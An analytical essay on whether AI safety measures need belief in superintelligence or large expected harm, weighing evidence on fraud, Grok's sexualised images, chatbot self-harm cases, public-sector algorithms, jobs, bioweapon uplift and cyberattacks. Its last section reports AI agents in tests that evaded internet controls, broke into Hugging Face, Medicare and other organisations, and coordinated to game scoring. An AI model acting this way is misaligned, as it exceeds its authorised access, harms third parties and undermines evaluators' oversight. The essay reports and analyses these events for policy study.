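# Does concern about AI require belief in superintelligence or large expected harm?

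## Stating the claim and the measure it supports

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its best-known argument is that if developers build machines far more capable than people without knowing how to give them acceptable goals, humanity might lose control of its future or die out. Many people find this unconvincing. Some doubt that anyone will build such machines, and others think a disaster is very unlikely even if someone does. Both groups often conclude that they have no reason to support AI safety proposals.

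*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls superintelligence a matter of time and allows at least a 1% chance of it within five years. One commenter put the chance for any single decade far below 1% and rejected the post's conclusion. If this were the only argument for AI safety, refuting its premise would leave the field without a justification. Whether there are other arguments, and which proposals they support, depends on what "the case for AI safety" is meant to justify.

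### Concern, measures and restraint

People who argue about AI safety often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that AI deserves concern, meaning that its possible harms are likely or bad enough that someone should work on preventing them. The second is that a particular safety measure is justified, which also requires that the measure would work and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The third is that restraint is justified, where restraint means slowing, pausing or forgoing the development or release of AI systems, as distinct from making them safer while development continues.

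Participants in the debate hold these claims in almost every combination. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour preparing society to withstand catastrophic risks. But they argue that drastic interventions based on the premise that superintelligent AI would be hard to control would make things worse. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell points out that this argument does not apply to laws against existing harms, such as deepfakes.

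Belief in superintelligence does not settle how much to restrain AI development either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats superintelligence as a real prospect and proposes that rival states deter one another from monopolizing it by threatening cyberattacks to disable any project they see as a threat. In calmer times, development could go ahead slowly under multilateral supervision. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would instead block both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people in every area) while allowing many other kinds of AI to be built.

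### Capability and expected harm

From here on, "superintelligence" means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Other writers set a lower bar. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, AI researcher Grace (2022) discusses "superhuman" systems that are only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so a reader who dismisses the stronger version may still accept hers. Both definitions concern capability. The idea of superintelligence is also contested. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that it is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and argues against that view.

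Expected harm is a claim about probability and severity. It is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

E[H] = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths, the same as from a fault that is certain to kill 100. So someone who calls an AI catastrophe very unlikely has not shown that expected harm is small, since a rare outcome may be very severe and frequent minor harms may add up. Whether an expected harm counts as large also depends on the response being considered, because one large enough to justify a cheap inspection may be much too small to justify halting an industry.

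Existential catastrophe, the top of the severity scale, means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic, but as existential only if humanity can never recover its full potential. Severe harm is the broader term and covers many deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of political control, up to and including extinction.

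Capability and expected harm can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Large expected harm | Small expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | A system that outthinks people has goals in conflict with theirs and takes control | Many superintelligent systems have goals close to human ones; life speeds up and gets no worse |
| **No superintelligence** | Unreliable or misused AI of ordinary ability helps to start a war or spread a pathogen | A program that sorts holiday photographs sometimes mislabels one |

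The top left cell is the classic argument. The mathematician Häggström (2024) states its premises in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. People could build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world, and could do so fairly soon. Unless its makers align its goals closely with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Only the premise about goals introduces harm, so without it the argument gives no reason to fear a very capable machine.

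Grace disputes that premise, and her objections fill the top right cell. She imagines a world with many superintelligent systems whose training instilled human-like goals imperfectly. Someone who heard one system's intentions described could not tell whether they belonged to an AI or a person. She is describing what might happen if small errors in an AI's goals turn out to be harmless, and she does not predict that they will be.

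The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave an early and blunt statement of the position in the bottom left cell in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023). He worried about "mediocre AI", unreliable software with many users and growing access to the outside world. He argued that the critical variable is power, which often depends on access, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He thought that terrorism aided by language models might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of pathogens, and admitted that nobody knew how likely this was. His example shows that severe harm is possible without superintelligence, but placing it firmly in the column for large expected harm also requires evidence about probability.

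A condition is *necessary* for a result if the result cannot occur without it. A language model must have access to an e-mail account to send fraudulent e-mails by itself, so access is necessary, but it does not guarantee fraud, since most models with access send no fraudulent e-mails. A condition is *sufficient* if it guarantees the result. If a self-driving car's software steers it into a pedestrian and kills her, that is sufficient for AI to have caused a death, but it is not necessary, since other accidents could also do so. Häggström's premises, if true, may be sufficient for concern about AI, but a sceptic who rejects them and therefore drops all concern is treating them as necessary.

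A claim that justifies concern about AI does not necessarily justify a particular measure. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive next year, an audit that could not detect the system's goals would do little to address them.

### Three measures of rising cost

Three proposals serve as test cases. The least demanding is a duty on AI developers to report incidents, meaning cases where a system caused harm or nearly did, and to let independent auditors check their safety practices. This would require staff time and fees, and developers would lose some secrecy. The second is public funding of safety research, for instance on methods for reading a model's internal workings. Taxpayers bear the cost and the results may come late or never, but no developer has to stop anything. The most demanding proposal, and the only one that counts as restraint, is a pause in training frontier models,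 the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A pause delays whatever good those models would have done, and governments would have to enforce it against firms and countries with strong reasons to carry on.

The measures also differ in the harms they could prevent. Incident reporting can draw on events that have already happened; *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a public database with over 1,000 of them. A training pause does nothing about a faulty face-recognition system that a police force already uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes from AI to civilizational collapse, similarly argues that severe harm can arise through different pathways, and that a safeguard may close one and leave others open. It adds that preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a cascade of failures and keeping the capacity to recover each need their own evidence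 of effectiveness. A premise essential to the case for a pause may be irrelevant to the case for an audit. Whether the case for a measure requires belief in superintelligence or large expected harm therefore has to be considered separately for each of the three, and the answers may differ.

### How two fields came to argue

The idea of superintelligence dates back to at least 1966, when the mathematician Irving Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,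 which restated the philosophical concerns as engineering problems such as unwanted side effects and systems that game the measure of their success.

AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of older traditions of studying how algorithms affect society, as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts. It gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms. Its concerns include biased decisions, privacy and accountability. The field has had two main conferences of its own since 2018.

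In October 2016, the risk researcher Baum (2016) described a dispute between one camp that wanted immediate action against superintelligence and another that dismissed the fear as speculative. He agreed with the sceptics that the AI of that time was nowhere close to superintelligent, but he thought both camps should want some of the same things, including research on side effects. He saw a military drone that kills civilians and a future stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people as instances of the same unsolved technical problem.

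In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Häggström describes a surge of complaints afterwards, mainly that talk of doomsday distracts from present harm (harm that AI systems already in use have caused or are causing). Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk a "ghost story".

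Marcus fits neither camp. Days after the extinction statement, he told the Taipei Times (2023) that he was not personally that concerned about extinction, at least for now, and worried more about systems that their makers could not control well. He also thought language models had little to do with superintelligence, yet he had signed the March letter calling for restraint. His signature shows that people support the most demanding of the three measures for different reasons, though it does not prove him right.

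The two fields' published work remains largely separate. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83% of co-author ties in their network joined people from the same side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they engage with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure can make the divide look larger than it is, because it includes technical papers that had no reason to mention ethics. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field. The same study found both fields working on some common problems, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and methods for auditing AI systems, which is directly relevant to the cheapest of the three measures.

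### What counts as AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think the way AI safety is defined is part of the problem. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harm can be of any size, so work on biased software qualifies, as does work on preventing human extinction. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems, and an "Engineering Conception", which limits the field to the methods of safety engineering.

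They judge a definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. On the first point, they observe that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Some catastrophes, such as people permanently losing political power because democracy has been undermined, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

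*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how far safety research addresses harm to Black communities, gives this some support. Of the 2,182 AI safety papers it counted, 28 (1.3%) concerned catastrophic risk, and 37% did not frame their work around any harm. These figures reflect only stated concerns, and a researcher may study ways around a model's safeguards out of fear of bioterrorism without saying so in the abstract. Even so, a definition that makes preventing catastrophe the field's purpose fits poorly with most of its output.

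On reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks projects by how much they are expected to help prevent harm of any kind with one that ranks them only by how much they help prevent catastrophe. The narrower community automatically ranks useful work on present harm lower and excludes the experts who do it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that the broader community would neglect catastrophe by arguing that catastrophic risks would lose only their automatic priority. The broader community would still put those risks first if preventing them does the most good, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that preventing them does not.

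This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. The broad community comes out ahead because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by how much harm they prevent. Real institutions with a broad remit may not do this, and may instead prioritize harms that are easy to measure. People focused on existential risk have had that fear for some time. In *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, recalls that his community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks this was partly to gain legitimacy by including problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. Some of them later promoted the term "AI existential safety" to stop the dilution.

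A broad concept of safety has another drawback, according to Fearnley and Habli (2025) in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They start from safety science, the discipline behind industrial safety standards, which defines a safe system as one free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Compared with that definition, systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to emotional wellbeing are all recent additions. The expansion lets risk assessors see more of what AI does and pushes developers to specify which harms they have guarded against, but it has also set factions within the field against each other. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after an international AI safety summit in 2023 that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

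Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power, or about openness as a value in itself, unless they bear on harm. But it includes harms that a sceptic about superintelligence already recognises, so he has no ground for saying that AI safety doesn't concern him. He can still object to any given measure, because defining the field leaves open how much anyone should give up for it.

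## Working out what present harms can justify

A sceptic about superintelligence can accept that AI has already hurt people and still ask what follows. A case for a particular measure, built only on present harm, has to establish four things:

1. The harm occurred.
2. AI helped to cause it, and was not just present when it happened.
3. The harm is large compared with what would have happened anyway.
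4. The measure would reduce it.

Multiplying the last three gives a rough estimate of a measure's benefit. Let H be the harm in cases that involved AI, c the share of that harm that would not have happened without AI, and e the share of that extra harm the measure would prevent. The benefit is H × c × e. If AI-assisted scams cost $900 million a year, half of that would have been lost to older methods anyway, and a rule prevents a tenth of the rest, the rule saves $45 million a year. That saving still has to be compared with the cost of the rule. Public discussion tends to include an estimate of H but not of c or e.

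Catalogues of AI risk don't establish how much harm AI is doing now. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, including discrimination, misuse and socioeconomic harm. It includes risks because someone named them, whether or not they have ever hurt anyone. In 21% of the risks coded by cause, the responsible party was ambiguous or the harm arose from people and AI interacting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closer to evidence of actual harm, but it warns that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. Because it focuses on general-purpose AI, it also leaves out much of the simpler software that governments use to decide who gets benefits.

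### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints from the public about internet crime that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. These losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. The FBI did not record this category in earlier years, so there is no trend to report yet.

The average AI-linked complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from the type of scam, so it isn't strong evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative. Investment scams, where victims pay into fake trading schemes, cause unusually large losses and make up 19% of AI-linked complaints, compared with 7% of all complaints. If they made up 7% of both, the AI-linked average would fall to about $24,000. Even the remaining difference may exist because better organised gangs started using AI first.

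These figures also depend on what victims noticed. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for investment scams overall. The FBI takes this gap as showing that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but it doesn't show that, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers had not used AI. Victims may well be failing to notice AI, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

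The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the amount people reported. So the $6.3 billion estimate seems to reflect a general assumption about under-reporting more than evidence specific to AI.

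The share that AI added is even harder to estimate. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. Companies and other victims lost $3 billion this way in 2025. Only $30 million of that had a reported AI link, so criminals did not need AI to profit from this fraud.

The record of voice-cloning fraud supports a duty of care on the companies that sell the tools and the banks that transfer the money. It gives little support to limits on training new models, since scammers already have cheap or free tools that require no expertise. Better models might make fraud worse, but that forecast needs its own evidence.

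### Sexual images made without consent

Harm is much easier to attribute to software when the software makes the harmful thing itself. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times article, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

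Estimates of how many were sexualised depend on the method. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated conservatively that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, used a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated the share at 65%, or just over three million images. Its count included men and children, and treated images of people in swimwear as sexualised.

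The group also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample and scaled up to Grok's total output for the period, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts at 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and misclassified images would widen that range, but even 19,000 would be a very serious harm.

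Neither estimate measured consent. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That share can't be applied to the three million images, because the posts were requests to Grok and the images had already been classed as sexual.

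Tools for making such images existed before Grok, so some of this abuse would have happened anyway. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A deepfake video is often worse than a picture of someone in a bikini, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But it is hard to believe that more than a small part of Grok's output would have appeared elsewhere in the same nine days.

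X's restrictions on Grok provide some evidence on whether such measures work. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later it barred requests to its public Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis, though it still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content privately. Reuters later found that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026). The restrictions reduced public harassment, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the activity moved to the app and website.

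Labels and detection tools are weaker remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Identifying a fake also does not much help someone whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her, even if they all know it is fake.

The evidence therefore favours banning this use and giving platforms a duty to prevent it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In September, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images.

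This may justify rules about what image models are trained on, since filtering out sexual content makes such images harder to produce, but it doesn't require a limit on how capable the models may become. Controls before release are easier to justify for open-weight models, because users can download them and bypass the safeguards.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The Grok episode also shows what can go wrong with incident databases. People submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and editors group them into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that identifies incidents in news coverage automatically. Its record *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers around three million images, but a simple count of records would give it the same weight as a record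 about a single cloned voice. The record's AI-generated summary also calls all of the images non-consensual, although the underlying estimate did not measure consent.

Incidents can also be overcounted, when two articles about the same event are recorded as two incidents. And an event is recorded only if the press covers it. Reporters write about a famous victim or a new kind of failure, but lose interest as similar cases accumulate. Victims of fraud and sexual abuse often tell nobody, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

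Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how often use leads to harm, because that also depends on the number of uses. Suppose a database records 100 harmful incidents in a year when people use a type of system 10 million times, and 300 in a year when they use it 100 million times. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million uses to 3. The OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users or more journalists covering the subject, and probably reflects all three.

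Unlike press reports, surveys give some idea of how common a harm is, because they also count people who have not experienced it. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them, though respondents can misremember or not know that such images exist.

Incident databases are still useful for showing that a type of failure is possible and how it happened. A law requiring developers to report incidents would improve on these databases considerably, if it also required them to report how many people used the system.

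### Chatbots and self-harm

In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the parties dispute whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

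The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' claims could be partly true, since a system can recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation.

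In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Roughly one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service this widely used will have many such users whatever effect it has on them. Some may get help sooner because they use it.

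Measuring the difference the chatbot makes requires comparing similar people who had different versions of it, or none. Only the companies have most of the data for that. OpenAI reported that an updated model met the company's own standard for replies in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This is encouraging, but the test measured the replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

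Product liability law fits this harm because a court only has to decide whether a design defect probably contributed to one person's death, which it can do without knowing how common such deaths are. The uncertainty about chatbots' overall effects also supports independent audits, with access to company data, of how they respond to users in crisis. It doesn't support banning chatbots for everyone, because their net effect may be good, or halting the training of new ones, because a newer model may well respond better.

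### Decisions by public bodies

The best-established cases of wrongful automated decisions are older, because official inquiries have had time to finish, and they involve much cruder software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked benefit claims by taking people's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and then claimed benefits for six months, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no job. The government then demanded money back. In 2021 a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

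That is division, and few people would call it AI. The Dutch tax authority used more sophisticated software, a self-learning model that selected childcare benefit claims for scrutiny. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory and unlawful. But the model only influenced whom officials checked. Officials then applied strict recovery rules, under which a small error could cost a family its whole benefit, and tens of thousands of families suffered as a result. Without the model, the tax authority would still have ruined many of the same families, though the share of immigrants among them would probably have been different.

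An audit is the obvious remedy here. An auditor who looked at the list of inputs would have seen the citizenship indicator, and one who worked through a few cases by hand would have caught the averaging. People also need reasons for a decision and a way to appeal it, and a ban on using nationality to score risk is easy to justify. Neither scandal involved a frontier model, so neither supports rules on frontier developers. But both show that a system with almost no capability can do serious damage when a government gives it power over people's income.

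### Young workers' jobs

Whether AI has reduced employment among young people is still in dispute. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company shrinking overall would not produce the result.

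Other studies from 2025 found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a drop among people in their early twenties in a few occupations could easily disappear in an average over everyone.

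The harder problem for the payroll study is separating AI's effect from other changes after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Software developers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, were also among the most exposed to that slump. Controlling for shocks to each firm removes some of this effect, but it doesn't account for a firm's decision to cut junior programmers first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, concluded that for now AI agents complement workers more than they replace them. That judgement is from February 2026 and could soon be out of date as agents take on longer tasks.

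If the effect is real, product liability and safety audits would do nothing about it, because an AI system that does a junior analyst's work well isn't defective. The natural remedies are retraining, income support and better employment data. A pause in AI training might slow future displacement, but anyone arguing for one on these grounds would be relying on a prediction about better models, and would have to weigh the benefits of cheaper work.

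### The consumer-protection objection

A sceptic may accept all of this and say it has nothing to do with AI safety. Fraud is already a crime. Product liability covers defective products, discrimination law covers biased decisions, and unemployment insurance supports people who lose their jobs. On this view, governments should enforce existing law and drop the special concern about AI.

Much of this is right. Most of the remedies above extend existing law, and Britain's investigation into Grok rests on the Online Safety Act, which applies to online platforms generally. The argument is a weak objection to AI safety in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense, since work that reduces harm from AI counts whichever agency does it. But it does mean that anyone who wants new duties for AI developers has to explain what ordinary law would miss.

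The scale and speed of some present harms are one reason to require checks before release. At the peak, users had Grok undress people thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Ofcom opened its investigation in January and was still deciding in October whether X had complied with its duties. If Ofcom finds grounds to think X failed, it must let X respond before making a final decision. A process that takes most of a year can punish a company, but it is too slow to stop something that does most of its damage in nine days.

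The other answer is opacity. Consumer protection relies heavily on complaints, and people can only complain about what they can see. A fraud victim may not know that the voice was synthetic, and a family on benefits cannot see its risk score. Outsiders who try to investigate may be shut out. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. Ofcom had legal powers to demand information, and it found a problem it had not been looking for. In certain circumstances, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could still view pornographic material on X. X then changed its service. Independent audits would give auditors that kind of access before a scandal.

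This reply has limits. Social networks spread harm quickly and hid how they worked long before chatbots, so part of the argument is for regulating large platforms rather than AI in particular. X would also have learned little from an audit of Grok that it could not read on its own site. X lacked a reason to act sooner, and an audit provides one only if penalties follow from it.

Present harms can also justify some public research. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments must fund research on AI systems that manipulate people, and can justify it without invoking superintelligence. They object to making extinction a global priority because attention and money are finite. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also argues that most effort should go to more urgent problems, partly because AI progress had slowed, a claim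 that has not held up. The argument about priorities is still reasonable, but it favours research that could plausibly help against known harms, such as work on detecting manipulation, over safety research in general.

This record provides very little support for a pause in training frontier models, since even Grok made its images with a model that had already been trained.

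## Finding severe harms that need no superintelligence

Robodebt and the Grok episode did serious damage, but neither killed people on a large scale, crippled an economy or ended a democracy. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can still think AI might do such things. Some routes to these harms need only systems that people already use, while others need AI that can replace people in most jobs. Each route also depends on a step for which the evidence is thin.

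### Biological weapons

The worry about biology is that AI will help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. The worst plausible outcome is an engineered pandemic that kills millions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of misuse from the classic worry about machines with bad goals, because the two assume different capabilities. A model that helps a terrorist has to know virology and explain it well, but it needs no goals of its own and can be less skilled than the best virologists.

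Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers adapted a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. But someone would still have had to make them.

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help with the practical work is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques,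 and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it.

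Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which under their model has a 95% chance of containing the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have more than doubled the novices' chances of success, or reduced them by about a quarter.

The null result is only weak evidence that such models are safe. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one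 project, none of which the trial required.

Developers' own tests cover newer models and more skilled users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The first conclusion is compatible with the trial, since a trained team can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a novice. But Anthropic was judging its own product, which is a good reason for independent auditors to repeat the tests.

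The step most likely to fail is turning good advice into a usable weapon. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they lacked hands-on skill more than information. Even so, participants with AI started more of the tasks and got further through the steps. A small improvement in each attempt could matter if it also led many more people to try.

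### Cyberattacks

AI has had more effect on hacking, where an attack needs no laboratory. The capability this route assumes already exists. Attackers now use AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In an incident Microsoft described in November 2026, an agent took five minutes to get from its first search to data in a cloud service that protects digital secrets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that month that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, according to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*. Many of the weaknesses were familiar, but attackers could exploit them faster and more cheaply.

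Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data, according to Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026).

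These reports cover break-ins much more than damage. South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 companies in about five weeks, but Eurasia Review cautions that nobody has established that AI was behind all of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. This classification describes what the model could do and doesn't measure any harm.

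The worst plausible outcome is an attack that shuts down a country's power, hospitals or payment systems for weeks. The least certain step is from a break-in to lasting damage. A stolen password isn't enough by itself to stop a power station, operators can restore systems from backups, and defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws before attackers do.

A hack could also contribute to severe harm without doing much damage itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, think AI's effect on cyber security matters mainly because it could worsen relations between states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

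### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident was driven mainly by an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards.

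Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how its scoring worked. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

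OpenAI's agents also reached other organisations. One bypassed controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported no sign that these included patient records. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that harmful code from one model had run on 15 systems. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) adds that agents in training or evaluation read a research organisation's non-public data and altered another party's database.

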